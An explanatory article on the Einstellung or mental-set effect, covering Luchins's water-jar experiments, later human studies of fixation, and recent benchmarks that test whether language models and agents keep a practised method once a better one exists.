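# Einstellung in Learned Models: Testing Whether a System Keeps a Familiar Method After a Better One Exists

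## The water-jar experiment and what counts as fixation

The Einstellung effect, or fixation, occurs when practising a method makes a solver more likely to use it on a problem where a better method exists. *Einstellung* is German for "attitude" or "setting". The American psychologist Abraham Luchins made the term familiar with a 1942 monograph, whose arithmetic puzzles about measuring water with three jars remain the best-known way of producing the effect. Many psychologists now say "mental set" instead, as Sovansky and Ohlsson note in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (2016), where WMC stands for working-memory capacity.

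An experimenter can give the same puzzles to an AI model. The model works through several problems that one long method solves, then gets a problem that a short method would also solve, and the experimenter records which method it uses. Interpreting the result takes more care than with a person, because a habit can be stored in several places in a model, and the model might have used the long method even without practice.

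### Luchins and the Berlin experiments

According to Lindorfer's *Mich interessiert nur eine Wissenschaft, die das lebendige intellektuelle und soziale Dasein*, Luchins (1914–2005) became Max Wertheimer's research assistant at the New School for Social Research in New York in 1936. Wertheimer was a founder of Gestalt psychology, whose members distrusted drill and thought good problem solving meant grasping how a situation fits together.

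The basic design predates Luchins's work. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces it to unpublished experiments that Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. They accustomed people to solving problems in one way and then set a test problem that also had an obvious, simple solution. Luchins made the subject his doctoral thesis at New York University. In his 1993 talk *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, he recalled that Wertheimer would not let him publish the thesis by itself and wanted all the related experiments in one monograph, which took nearly three more years. Luchins wrote much of the later work with his wife, the mathematician Edith Hirsch Luchins.

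### One problem of each type

The solver has three jars, A, B and C, and as much water as needed. Each problem gives the jars' capacities and a goal amount, and the solver has to say how to measure it out. The jars have no markings, so every solution consists of adding and subtracting whole jarfuls. Luchins first taught the idea with a two-jar example, in which the solver gets 20 units from jars of 29 and 3 units by filling the large jar and pouring off the small one three times.

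A *practice problem* (psychologists also say "set problem") is meant to be solvable only by the long method. Suppose jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure 100. The solver fills B, pours off enough to fill A, which leaves 106, and then fills C twice, which leaves 100. This is the *practised method*, written B − A − 2C. Subtracting C from A gives 18 and adding them gives 24, so neither shortcut works.

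In a *critical problem*, the jar sizes are chosen so that both the practised method and the *direct method* work. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the practised method gives 49 − 23 − 6 = 20. The direct method is to fill the first jar and pour off enough to fill the third (A − C), which gives 23 − 3 = 20. In other critical problems, the direct method is A + C.

An *extinction problem* is one where the practised method fails and the direct method works. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6, the practised method gives 39 − 14 − 16 = 9, which is wrong, while the direct method, A − C, gives 14 − 8 = 6. A *recovery problem* is a critical problem that comes after the extinction problem.

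| Type | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | Direct method gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 or 24 (fails) |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20, by A − C |
| Extinction | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 (fails) | 6, by A − C |
| Recovery | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 22, by A + C |

The extinction problem in the table comes from *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012). Luchins's own extinction problem used jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a goal of 25, for which the practised method gives 42. The 2012 version is harder to tell apart from a critical problem. Luchins's list ends with jars of 14, 36 and 8 and a goal of 6, which both methods solve, and changing jar B by three units is enough to make the practised method fail.

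The word "only" in the definition of a practice problem is a little too strong for the classic list. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Tohoku University paper on fifteen years of students given the same problem, points out that B − 9C also solves the first practice problem, since 127 − 9 × 3 is 100. It also notes that filling C six times solves Luchins's critical problem with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18. The fourth practice problem, with jars of 9, 42 and 6 and a goal of 21, has a worse flaw, because A + 2C solves it in fewer steps than the practised method. Few people may notice such solutions, but a program that searches through combinations will find them, so a scorer needs a category for correct answers reached by other methods.

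### What each phase can show

After the example, Luchins gave five practice problems, two critical problems, one extinction problem and two recovery problems, in that order. Greenberg and colleagues later gave up to ten practice problems, moving a participant on after six correct solutions, and ended with two extinction problems, omitting the recovery problems. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) kept the rest of Luchins's order but gave different groups 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems.

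The practice phase shows that the solver knows the long method and can carry it out. It cannot show fixation, because the practice problems are not designed to have another method that the solver could use instead.

Both methods give the right answer on the critical problems, so a count of correct answers would not show the effect. The experimenter has to look at the working to see which method each person used. Someone who used the long method may have overlooked the short one, or may have seen it and not bothered to use it.

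The long method does not solve the extinction problem, so a solver who was content with it now has a reason to look further. The experimenter can see whether the solver finds A − C, gives a wrong answer, or takes a long time. Shulman lists solving time as Luchins's measure for this phase. Greenberg and colleagues counted a response to an extinction problem as rigid if the participant used the long formula or needed more than 60 seconds.

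Recovery problems, like the earlier critical problems, can be solved by either B − A − 2C or the direct method. A solver who got the extinction problem right has just used the direct method, so failure to find that method can't explain a return to B − A − 2C. A solver who failed the extinction problem may never have found the direct method, so the two cases need separate counts.

### Fixation as a difference

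A solver who uses the long method on a critical problem has not thereby shown fixation. Some solvers would use it anyway. The experiment therefore needs a *no-practice control*: the same test problems for a solver that has had no practice problems, as in the zero condition of Crooks and McNeil. For a given critical problem,

fixation = P(practised method | practice) − P(practised method | no practice),

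where P is the probability that the solver uses the practised method under the stated condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of practised solvers and 10% of unpractised solvers use B − A − 2C on the problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3. Fixation is then 70 percentage points. If 80% of the unpractised solvers use it as well, fixation is zero, however clumsy the method looks. On an extinction problem the corresponding quantity is the difference in failure rates.

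Greenberg and colleagues gave participants one point for each critical or extinction problem they solved with the long formula. This score suits their question, which was whether meditators and non-meditators differ. But because every group had done the practice problems, the score cannot by itself separate the effect of that practice from a general preference for long solutions.

The definition also depends on what counts as "better". Shulman objected that someone who has the long method ready can finish a critical problem in seconds and might lose time looking for a shorter way, so it is sensible to carry on. The strength of this objection depends on the instructions. Greenberg and colleagues told participants to use the simplest and shortest solution, which makes the long method a departure from the task. Crooks and McNeil asked for speed with accuracy, which leaves more room for Shulman's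 objection. An experiment on a model also has to specify the standard in its instructions, for example by asking for the fewest pours.

### Inability, functional fixedness and perseveration

Several other failures produce similar behaviour, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. Crooks and McNeil list perseveration and functional fixedness among about a dozen terms that overlap with Einstellung. The distinctions matter for experiments on models because different failures call for different controls.

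*Inability* means the solver cannot find or carry out the better method even without practice on the familiar one. Luchins recalled that most children in certain fourth-grade classes could not solve his problems at all. A wrong answer from such a child on the extinction problem is not evidence of a habit. Comparing results with the no-practice control helps distinguish inability from habit.

*Functional fixedness* concerns the use of an object. In Duncker's box problem, which Ebel, Völter and colleagues (2024) describe in *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, people have to attach candles to a wall using tacks and boxes. Someone who sees a box full of tacks as a container may overlook it as a shelf. The object's apparent purpose is the obstacle, even if the person has not practised any sequence of steps. Ebel and colleagues still used the same kind of comparison as the water-jar control.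 They let some chimpanzees drink through a hose, then gave them and chimpanzees without that experience a task that required using the hose to push food out of a tube.

*Perseveration* is repeating a choice after feedback has shown that it no longer works. The usual test is the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to infer the current rule from feedback. In the version Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023) used in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, a person makes a perseverative error if they sort by colour, see the word "SWITCH" and sort by colour again. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* does not count the first mistake after an unannounced rule change, because the child has had no sign of the change. A solver can be fixated on a critical water-jar problem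 without perseverating, because the practised method still gives the right answer. They would be perseverating if they offered B − A − 2C again after the experimenter marked it wrong on the extinction problem.

### Models, weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. Its *weights* are the numbers inside it that training sets and that normally stay fixed in use. Training usually works by *gradient descent*. The training program measures the model's error on some examples as a single number, the loss L. It then works out how L would change with a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L:

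w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. The program repeats this update many times on different examples.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training changes the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. On a critical water-jar problem, a reward for correct answers alone gives B − A − 2C and A − C the same score, but a reward that also counts pours scores them differently.

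The *context* is the text a model has when it replies, including its instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any retrieved memories. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) states that, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, a reply depends on the weights, the context and a random draw among the options they allow. Each reply is therefore one sample, so estimating fixation takes many runs.

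An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes and acts on its environment, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. Agents are relevant to fixation because a method an agent adopts early in a task stays in its record of the work while it decides what to do next.

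### Three places where a method can sit

A familiar method can be stored in the model's weights, in its context, or in an external memory that software feeds back into the context. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the memory of language models in the same way.

If a model uses long solutions to jar problems in a new conversation, before any practice, it is following a *training default*, meaning a method it favours because of its training. The default is in the weights, so starting another conversation doesn't change it. Changing it requires further training or editing the weights directly.

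Five solved practice problems earlier in a conversation put the method in the model's context. A *fresh start*, meaning a new conversation with nothing carried over, removes them without changing the weights. An experimenter can therefore test the same model with and without practice as often as necessary, which is an advantage over experiments on people. Greenberg and colleagues gave each participant the water-jar task only once, because the extinction problems reveal the short solution and spoil a second test. The weights still affect how a model performs after practice, since they determine how strongly it follows a pattern in its context.

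External memory is a store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database. Liang and colleagues describe one design, a skill library, that stores pieces of working code under descriptions of what they do. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that retrieved documents must enter the prompt before the model can use them. A stored method therefore affects a reply like an earlier turn of the conversation does, but it remains available in a new conversation unless the experimenter also empties or disconnects the store. Retrieval often works by similarity, and a critical problem looks just like a practice problem, with three jars and a goal. An agent that has saved B − A − 2C as a successful method is therefore likely to retrieve it for a problem that A − C would solve.

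## Experiments on people

Luchins gave his problems to thousands of people of different ages and levels of schooling. Shulman reports the results for one group of college freshmen, who used the long method in 77% of their solutions to the two early critical problems. They still used it in more than 60% of their solutions to the recovery problems, even though they had just met a problem that the long method could not solve.

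Many of Luchins's practised participants called the extinction problem insoluble, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. A control group that received only this problem solved it quickly, so difficult arithmetic did not cause the failures. Popular accounts give failure rates of 64% with practice and 5% without it, but do not make clear which of Luchins's many groups these figures describe.

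### Warnings and time pressure

Luchins also told people "Don't be blind." More than half of them then found the short A + C solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The warning may have worked partly by changing the task, since it implied that there was something to see. People who had assumed any correct answer would do now had a reason to keep looking.

Hurrying people made them more likely to keep the familiar method. Shulman reports that under time pressure Luchins's participants kept using the long method, even where the direct method would have saved them time. In 1950 the psychologist Milton Rokeach varied how long people had to think between seeing a problem and writing an answer, and the groups with the least time gave the most rigid solutions. Looking for an alternative takes time, so a person in a hurry is likely to use the method already in mind.

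Abraham and Edith Luchins tried several other remedies, without much success. In a 1950 version, they gave people real jars and liquid instead of numbers on paper. The effect hardly weakened, which they blamed on people's existing attitudes to arithmetic. They wrote at the start of their paper, as quoted by Psychology Software Tools, that most earlier attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had also failed. Abraham Luchins objected to habit only when "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual".

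In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, Binz and Schulz (2022) reanalysed the data from Luchins's conditions and argued that a model in which people maximise reward under time limits accounts for all of them.

### The amount of practice

Luchins remarked that practice beyond a single problem did not change the effect, but he offered no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil tested this claim by recruiting 107 American undergraduates. They excluded ten because of errors in running the experiment and sixteen who already knew the jar problems, then randomly assigned each of the other 81 to one of six amounts of practice.

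| Practice problems | People (inferred) | Direct method on both early critical problems | Extinction problem solved | Direct method on both recovery problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 9 | 22% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 11 | 27% | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 12% | 75% | 38% |
| 40 | 14 | 7% | 43% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil do not state the group sizes, so the table uses the sizes that fit their percentages and totals for the early critical problems and the extinction problem. With these sizes, the recovery column adds up to 52 people, but they report 44, so that column may contain an error.

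The groups are so small that one person changes a percentage by five to eleven points. The percentage fell to 0% after ten practice problems and rose to 12% after twenty, a difference of two people.

Crooks and McNeil concluded that Luchins was wrong and that flexibility falls steadily as practice increases. Their results on the early critical problems are weak evidence for this. Most of the fall in that column, from 76% to 22%, comes with the first practice problem, and only eight people in the five practised groups used the direct method on both problems. The statistical trend that Crooks and McNeil report for these problems includes the group with no practice, so it partly reflects the difference between no practice and any practice, which Luchins never denied.

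The extinction problem is much better evidence against him. Of the 30 people who had done one, five or ten practice problems, 29 solved it, compared with 18 of the 30 who had done twenty or forty. The percentages in the recovery column also fall, from 89% after one practice problem to 29% after forty, although some of those who returned to the long method had never found the direct one.

One theory predicted that solvers would regain flexibility after a lot of practice, because a method that has become automatic takes little attention and leaves them free to notice a better one. Crooks and McNeil's students did get faster, averaging 41 seconds on the last of five practice problems and 18 seconds on the last of forty. But they showed no sign of regaining flexibility within that range.

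Forty arithmetic problems also take a long time, and some of the students may have been tired or bored by the end. The experiment had no group that did forty unrelated sums before the test, so it could not separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of habit. This flaw is serious because the case against Luchins depends mainly on the groups that did twenty and forty problems.

Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the results of Huang, Tang and Hu (2018), in *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*. They asked 32 Chinese students to remove part of a written character so that another real character remained. The familiar method is to remove a radical, a component that can stand as a unit, and the less familiar one is to remove a single stroke. Each student did many short runs, some with one practice character and some with five to eight, all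 solvable only by removing a radical. Each run ended with a test character that could be solved by both methods, and the student could give two answers. After the longer runs, students found fewer of the stroke solutions and took longer to find them, while their radical solutions were unaffected. In a second experiment, with 28 students and test characters that could be solved only by removing a stroke, longer practice made students slower but did not make them fail more often. Practice beyond one problem can therefore have an effect even when runs are short and the same people do both conditions.

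### Where people look

Eye tracking can help distinguish people who overlook the better method from people who ignore it, because it shows which parts of a problem a person looks at while still using the old method.

Bilalić and colleagues studied this with expert chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one. One was a well-known five-move sequence ending in a smothered mate, where the king's own pieces block its escape, and the other was a less familiar three-move mate. All the players quickly saw the five-move mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the lowest-rated of the three groups. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had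 missed the three-move mate found it.

To estimate the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to weaker players who had not seen the original. Success rates were 63%, 13% and 0% for three successively lower classes. By this comparison, having the familiar solution on the board reduced the experts to the level of players about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, below them. The estimate is rough because the Candidate Masters and the weakest class both scored 0%, and a still weaker class would have matched just as well.

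Bilalić and colleagues used new groups of Candidate Masters for the eye tracking. When both solutions were on the board, players kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate while they said they were searching for an alternative. Their reports, though possibly sincere, were a poor guide to what they were examining. The researchers infer that a recognised pattern steers attention towards information that fits it, which then makes the pattern look right. The effect also persisted after the familiar solution stopped working. Experts who had first struggled with the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, against 37 seconds for comparable experts who started with it.

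The chess players had formed their habit over years of play before the experiment, so the closest equivalent in a model is a default learned in training rather than a method in its context.

How strongly a familiar move holds a chess player's attention depends on how well it works. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of experts and novices on positions with a familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices rejected it, and both groups turned their attention elsewhere. The two cases resemble critical problems, where the familiar method still works, and extinction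 problems, where it fails.

Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, studied how people discover a better method while the old one still works. They tested 60 students at Nagoya University on a five-jar version of Luchins's task. In one problem, the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the goal was 14. The practised method was C − D − E, or 79 − 24 − 41, and the direct method was C − A, or 79 − 65. The jars that only the practised method needed were always on the right of the screen, and those for the direct method were on the left. The students worked on eight problems that required the practised method, then on fifty critical problems, far more than the two in Luchins's design.

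Of the 46 students in the main analysis, 31 eventually found the direct method, though they had no indication that the long one was inadequate. Most of them would have counted as fixated in a test with two critical problems. Fixation in this task was often temporary, so how much of it an experimenter sees depends on the number of critical problems.

The eye-movement analysis compared 21 students who found the direct method with 15 who never did. On the first practice problem after the introductory ones, the eventual finders spent 14% of their viewing time on the left-hand jars, and the others spent 16%. Two problems before the finders first reported the direct method, when they were still answering with the long one, their figure was 11%. The non-finders' figure at the corresponding stage was 3%. The finders had therefore kept paying some attention to the left-hand jars, rather than suddenly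 turning to them, while the others had largely stopped looking at them.

These figures do not establish that the wider attention caused the discovery. Some finders may already have suspected there was another method, although Ninomiya and colleagues interviewed everyone afterwards and excluded four who had delayed reporting it. They also estimated each non-finder's viewing pattern at the comparison point from a straight line fitted to that person's data. Their test for equal attention at the start could rule out only large differences, of about one standard deviation.

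People who think aloud while solving problems show a similar pattern. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder, summarises water-jar work in which participants searching for an alternative kept starting with the wrong jar.

Familiarity can also help and hinder within the same problem. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, gave 60 students 72 anagrams each. Each five-letter answer used all three letters in the centre of the screen and two of the three letters around them. The central letters formed either a word or a meaningless string, such as CUT or TCU for the answer TOUCH. Students took an average of 15.3 seconds to solve the anagrams with a word in the centre and 13.4 seconds to solve the others, with no reliable difference in how many they solved.

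When the central letters formed a word, each look at them was shorter, presumably because a word is easier to hold in memory. Each look at a surrounding letter was longer, which Ellis and Reingold attribute to the difficulty of fitting a new letter into something that already reads as a unit. The students had trouble using the information they needed even while looking at it, so misdirected attention cannot fully explain interference from familiar material. However, the study measures the effect of knowing words rather than of practising a method, so it bears on fixation only indirectly.

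### Training people to be more flexible

Greenberg and colleagues tested whether mindfulness meditation, which trains people to attend to present experience without judging it, would reduce the Einstellung effect. In their first experiment, 12 experienced meditators averaged 1.17 out of 5 for rigidity, and 15 people who had signed up for their first retreat averaged 2.93. The participants had chosen whether to meditate, so people who were already flexible may have been more likely to keep meditating for years.

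The second experiment addressed that problem by randomly assigning 76 students to a six-week course or a waiting list. After dropouts and exclusions, Greenberg and colleagues analysed 27 people in the course group and 26 in the waiting group. The course group scored 2.19 out of 6 and the waiting group 3.42. This is better evidence, but the difference is only moderately secure. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. The waiting group had no other course to attend, so the effect could come from the group meetings, an instructor's attention or an expectation of improvement.

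The jar test works only once per person, so Greenberg and colleagues used a letter maze to compare the groups before the course. In the maze, a long route works at first and a short diagonal becomes available later. The future meditators already scored somewhat lower (2.78 against 3.50), though the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in both experiments did the practice problems, so a lower score might mean only that meditators more carefully follow an instruction to find the shortest solution.

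Specific warnings may reduce fixation with less effort than weeks of training. In *How to guard against fixation?* (2020), Neroni and Crilly concluded that showing people their own susceptibility works better than telling them about fixation in general.

### The dispute over rigidity as a trait

By 1950 psychologists were using the jar problems to measure rigidity in individuals, assuming that a person who kept using B − A − 2C would also be slow to change in other parts of life. Luchins had attributed the effect to special factors in the situation, and in 1951 he discussed this use of his experiment in *On Recent Usage of the Einstellung-Effect as a Test of Rigidity*.

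Some findings suggested a link with personality. Shulman describes a 1950 study by Meer and Gebhard in which only people they had classed as insecure failed the extinction problem. Nizharadzei (2011), in *The Einstellung-effect. Theory and experiment*, found a considerably weaker effect in people motivated mainly by success than in those motivated mainly by avoiding failure.

But scores also changed with circumstances. In another of the 1950 studies that Shulman reviews, Emory Cowen gave people a supposed personality test and then told some of them about unfavourable features of their character. They were then more rigid on the jar problems than people who had failed at a puzzle, who were more rigid than an undisturbed control group. People who expected criticism but received praise were less rigid than those who were criticised. Rigidity could still be a trait that circumstances affect,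 as anxiety is, but a single score is not enough to separate the trait from the effect of recent events. Crooks and McNeil's results show that a person's score also depends on how many practice problems the experimenter sets.

Different parts of the test do not always give the same result either. Robert Harris, also in 1950, put people under stress by criticising them and giving them an impossible problem. The stressed people took longer than unstressed people to solve the extinction problem, but they used the long method no more often on the critical problem. His conclusion about whether stress increases rigidity would therefore depend on which measure he chose.

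Shulman's complaint that the direct method saves hardly any effort is also a reason not to treat the score as a measure of a trait, since someone who works quickly and sees no point in searching may score high. He looked for tasks where the shortcut was worth taking. In one experiment, he let ten hungry rats learn a short, straight path to food, then used a harness to make each of them run a long zigzag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, the rats took the long path much more often than they had before the forced runs. The result suggests that repetition can maintain an inefficient habit, at least in rats, but it does not show that some individuals are generally more rigid than others.

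If rigidity is a general trait, the same people should score as rigid on different occasions and in different tasks. Greenberg and colleagues tested the same people on two tasks, the letter maze and the water jars, which share the same sequence of practice, critical and extinction problems. The correlation between the scores was only 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. About half of these people had taken a mindfulness course between the two tests, which could have disturbed the ranking, but a strong general trait should still have produced a higher correlation. Students with lower university entrance scores also tended to score as more rigid on the jars, so that test may partly measure academic ability.

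## Experiments that build the habit in a model's context or memory

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put the practice in a model's context or memory, some with Luchins's experiment in mind. They differ in whether the old method still works on the test problem and whether they record which method the model used.

### Practice on sums

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt that used twelve missing-number sums based on Marci DeCaro's 2016 research on people. Six were "complex" problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. The other six were "shortcut" problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can cancel the 7s and just add 5 and 9. The longer method still works on shortcut problems, so they are equivalent to the critical problems in the water-jar experiments.

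The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, all far behind current systems. Each attempted the shortcut problems either alone or after the six complex ones. One prompt gave worked examples, and another also asked the model to reason step by step. The table gives the published fractions as numbers of correct answers out of six.

| Model | Examples only: alone | Examples only: after complex problems | Step by step: alone | Step by step: after complex problems |
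|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Correct answers to the shortcut problems took one step under the first prompt and three under the second, whether or not the models had first practiced on the complex problems. If practice had caused fixation, the number of steps should have risen. Accuracy fell in only one of the six comparisons, by a single problem.

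Haq and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models show mental sets, because the models needed several steps to reach their higher accuracy. But the models took the extra steps when instructed to reason step by step, and models that had done no practice took them too. The number of steps also doesn't reliably show which method a model used, since a model can take three steps to write out the equation, cancel the 7s and add what is left.

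The paper's answer key also contains three errors. It gives 11 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, where the answer is 14. It gives 15 for both 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 and 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, where the answers are 16 and 19. If the researchers scored with this key, a model that solved every problem would be marked correct on five of the six complex problems and four of the six shortcut problems. Those are the highest scores in the results, and GPT-4o reached both when it reasoned step by step. The faulty key could explain why the larger models appeared to do better on complex problems than on shortcut ones.

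### Long histories and the 24 game

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,050 items. Each item is a long conversation followed by a question that a model can answer without using the conversation. In 350 "Cognitive Bias" items, a strategy that worked earlier interferes with solving a new problem. Another 350 "Task Boundary" items test whether a model wrongly applies rules from an old task to a new one. In 150 "Trauma" items, a user abuses the assistant for giving a correct answer that it later needs to give again, and in 200 "Safety" items, the conversation establishes a false belief. Only the Cognitive Bias items closely resemble Luchins's problems.

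The researchers first wrote seeds by hand, each specifying a subject, a trap, the correct answer and the habit or belief to establish. GPT-5.4 then expanded each seed into a conversation of 18 to 40 turns in three stages:

1. It introduced the habit and applied it repeatedly.
2. It added unrelated turns.
3. It wrote a final question that resembled the earlier material but changed the conditions.

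The final question could not contain a cue such as "ignore previous rules". Automated filters and human reviewers checked the results. The published construction prompt for the Cognitive Bias items, however, leaves out the unrelated turns and specifies 30 to 40 turns of continuous practice.

The main example uses the 24 game, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The history contains twenty puzzles, twelve of them solved with basic arithmetic, such as 3 × 4 × (8 − 6) for the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 8. The final puzzle has the numbers 0, 2, 2 and 8. Basic arithmetic cannot make 24 from these, but a factorial can. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is defined as 1, so 8 × (2 + 2 − 0!) = 8 × 3 = 24. Wang and colleagues report that a model found this solution without the history. With the history, it stayed with basic arithmetic and offered 8 ×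 (2 + 2) − 0, which is 32.

The example has a serious flaw. In the other eight of the twenty earlier puzzles, the assistant replies that it cannot make 24, but all eight have solutions if factorials are allowed. For 8, 7, 8 and 0, for instance, 8 + 8 + 7 + 0! is 24. A model that inferred the rules from the conversation would have good reason to think factorials are not allowed, particularly as the standard game excludes them and the final question does not mention them. Wang and colleagues argue that the model cannot have just assumed this, because it used a factorial when it had no conversation history. That rules out an assumption from training, but the model could still have inferred the restriction from the eight replies.

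### Critical and extinction problems in one score

The 24-game puzzle is an extinction problem, because the practised operations cannot solve it. The prompt used to construct the other Cognitive Bias items describes critical problems, in which the old strategy could still solve the final question, but only in an "absurdly tedious" way, while a much simpler method would solve it directly. The published results combine the two types, so they do not show whether the history made models use a clumsy method or miss the only one that worked.

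| History available to the model | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.95 | 63.23 |
| Full conversation | 44.36 | 50.87 |
| LightMem | 65.48 | 56.64 |
| EverMemOS | 54.23 | 48.80 |
| MemOS | 50.00 | 50.10 |
| SimpleMem | 46.66 | 47.18 |

The last four rows show memory systems, which compress or organise a conversation and supply parts of it to the model. The full conversation lowered the Cognitive Bias score by 26.6 points for Gemini and 12.4 for Qwen. LightMem had the smallest losses, at 5.5 and 6.6 points, but the other three systems lowered Qwen's score slightly more than the full conversation did. Compressing the history therefore does not reliably remove its effect.

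These scores come from GPT-5.2, which rated each response from 0 to 5 on correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, but rated 24-game responses only on correctness and format. They are not the percentage of problems on which a model used the old method. On a critical problem, an answer that uses the old method is still correct and may follow the requested format, so fixation should mostly affect the efficiency score.

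The fall of 26.6 points may include imitation of a wordy style as well as fixation on a method. The construction prompt requires every practice answer to include a section called "Technical Specification Check", to make tedious work seem compulsory. A model that switched to the short method but copied this section would still lose points for relevance and efficiency. Labelling the method used in each response would separate the two effects.

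Even without a history, both models scored lower on Cognitive Bias than on any other category, so some of their failures must have come from inability or from habits learned in training.

### The missing control and the warning prompt

A long history might harm performance simply by being long. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared conversations with and without the trap, but only for Task Boundary and Trauma items. In one Task Boundary item, a user insists that drone data must always appear in a strict XML format, spends 35 turns on unrelated office work, and then asks for a battery voltage as a simple number. A trapped model is expected to wrap the number in XML.

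On a set of Task Boundary items, the average score was 92.29 with no history, 94.39 with a similar conversation without the trap, and 31.05 with the trap. For Trauma, the scores were 86.73, 84.33 and 69.43. The trap clearly lowered scores in both categories. The Cognitive Bias items still need a comparable control, such as an equally long series of problems that require varied methods. Scores from a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also showed a large drop, but again on Task Boundary items.

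The results for history length have the same limitation. With a quarter of the history, the score fell from 92.29 to 36.03. It then declined to 32.63 with half, 31.58 with three quarters and 31.05 with all of it. The steep initial drop resembles Crooks and McNeil's finding that one practice problem produced most of the effect on early critical problems. But these items set out the rule in roughly the first five turns and follow it with unrelated talk, so a longer history mostly adds distraction rather than practice.

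Wang and colleagues also tested a warning prompt, AdaptiveMem, which instructs the model to work out the current task from the latest question alone, then keep only the earlier material that is clearly relevant. It also describes the benchmark's four kinds of trap, including the risk of staying with one solution path "out of inertia". On 200 randomly chosen items with the full history, the prompt raised Gemini's average by 11.8 points and Qwen's by 4.2. Across the whole benchmark, the full history had lowered their scores by about 24 and 11 points, so if the sample was typical, the prompt recovered somewhat less than half of the loss.

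The prompt did not make the models ignore useful memories. On LongMemEval, which tests recall from long conversations, it raised scores in four of six comparisons and left the other two unchanged. But the prompt lists the traps in the test, so it may work less well against other traps, and the published results do not report the gain for Cognitive Bias separately. Like Luchins's "Don't be blind", the prompt also implies that there is something to find.

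Each item ends after one test question, so MemTrapBench has no recovery problems and cannot show whether a switch to a new method lasts.

### Habits from an agent's own actions

In MemTrapBench, GPT-5.4 wrote the assistant's side of the conversation, but in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) the agents did the earlier work themselves, as Luchins's participants did with the practice problems. An agent completed a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, and the researchers silently changed one detail of the service before the final task. For example, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The service accepted a request with the old name but saved the event without its participants. The final task was therefore an extinction problem, but agents did not get the failure signal they get in tests where a tool visibly stops working.

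The experiment had two comparison groups, one with no earlier task and one whose earlier task used the current version of the service. The researchers ran each change between versions in both directions, so a preference from training for one version could not explain the overall result. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Six models succeeded on 100% of tasks with current experience, 63% with no experience and 23% with outdated experience, so outdated experience lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points compared with none.

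In those tests, relying on the earlier task was a reasonable guess because nothing in the documentation contradicted it. The results with complete documentation are better evidence of fixation. Agents without experience succeeded on 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, but those with outdated experience succeeded on only 26–49%. Their success rate was 49% even when the tool definition in their context listed the correct field.

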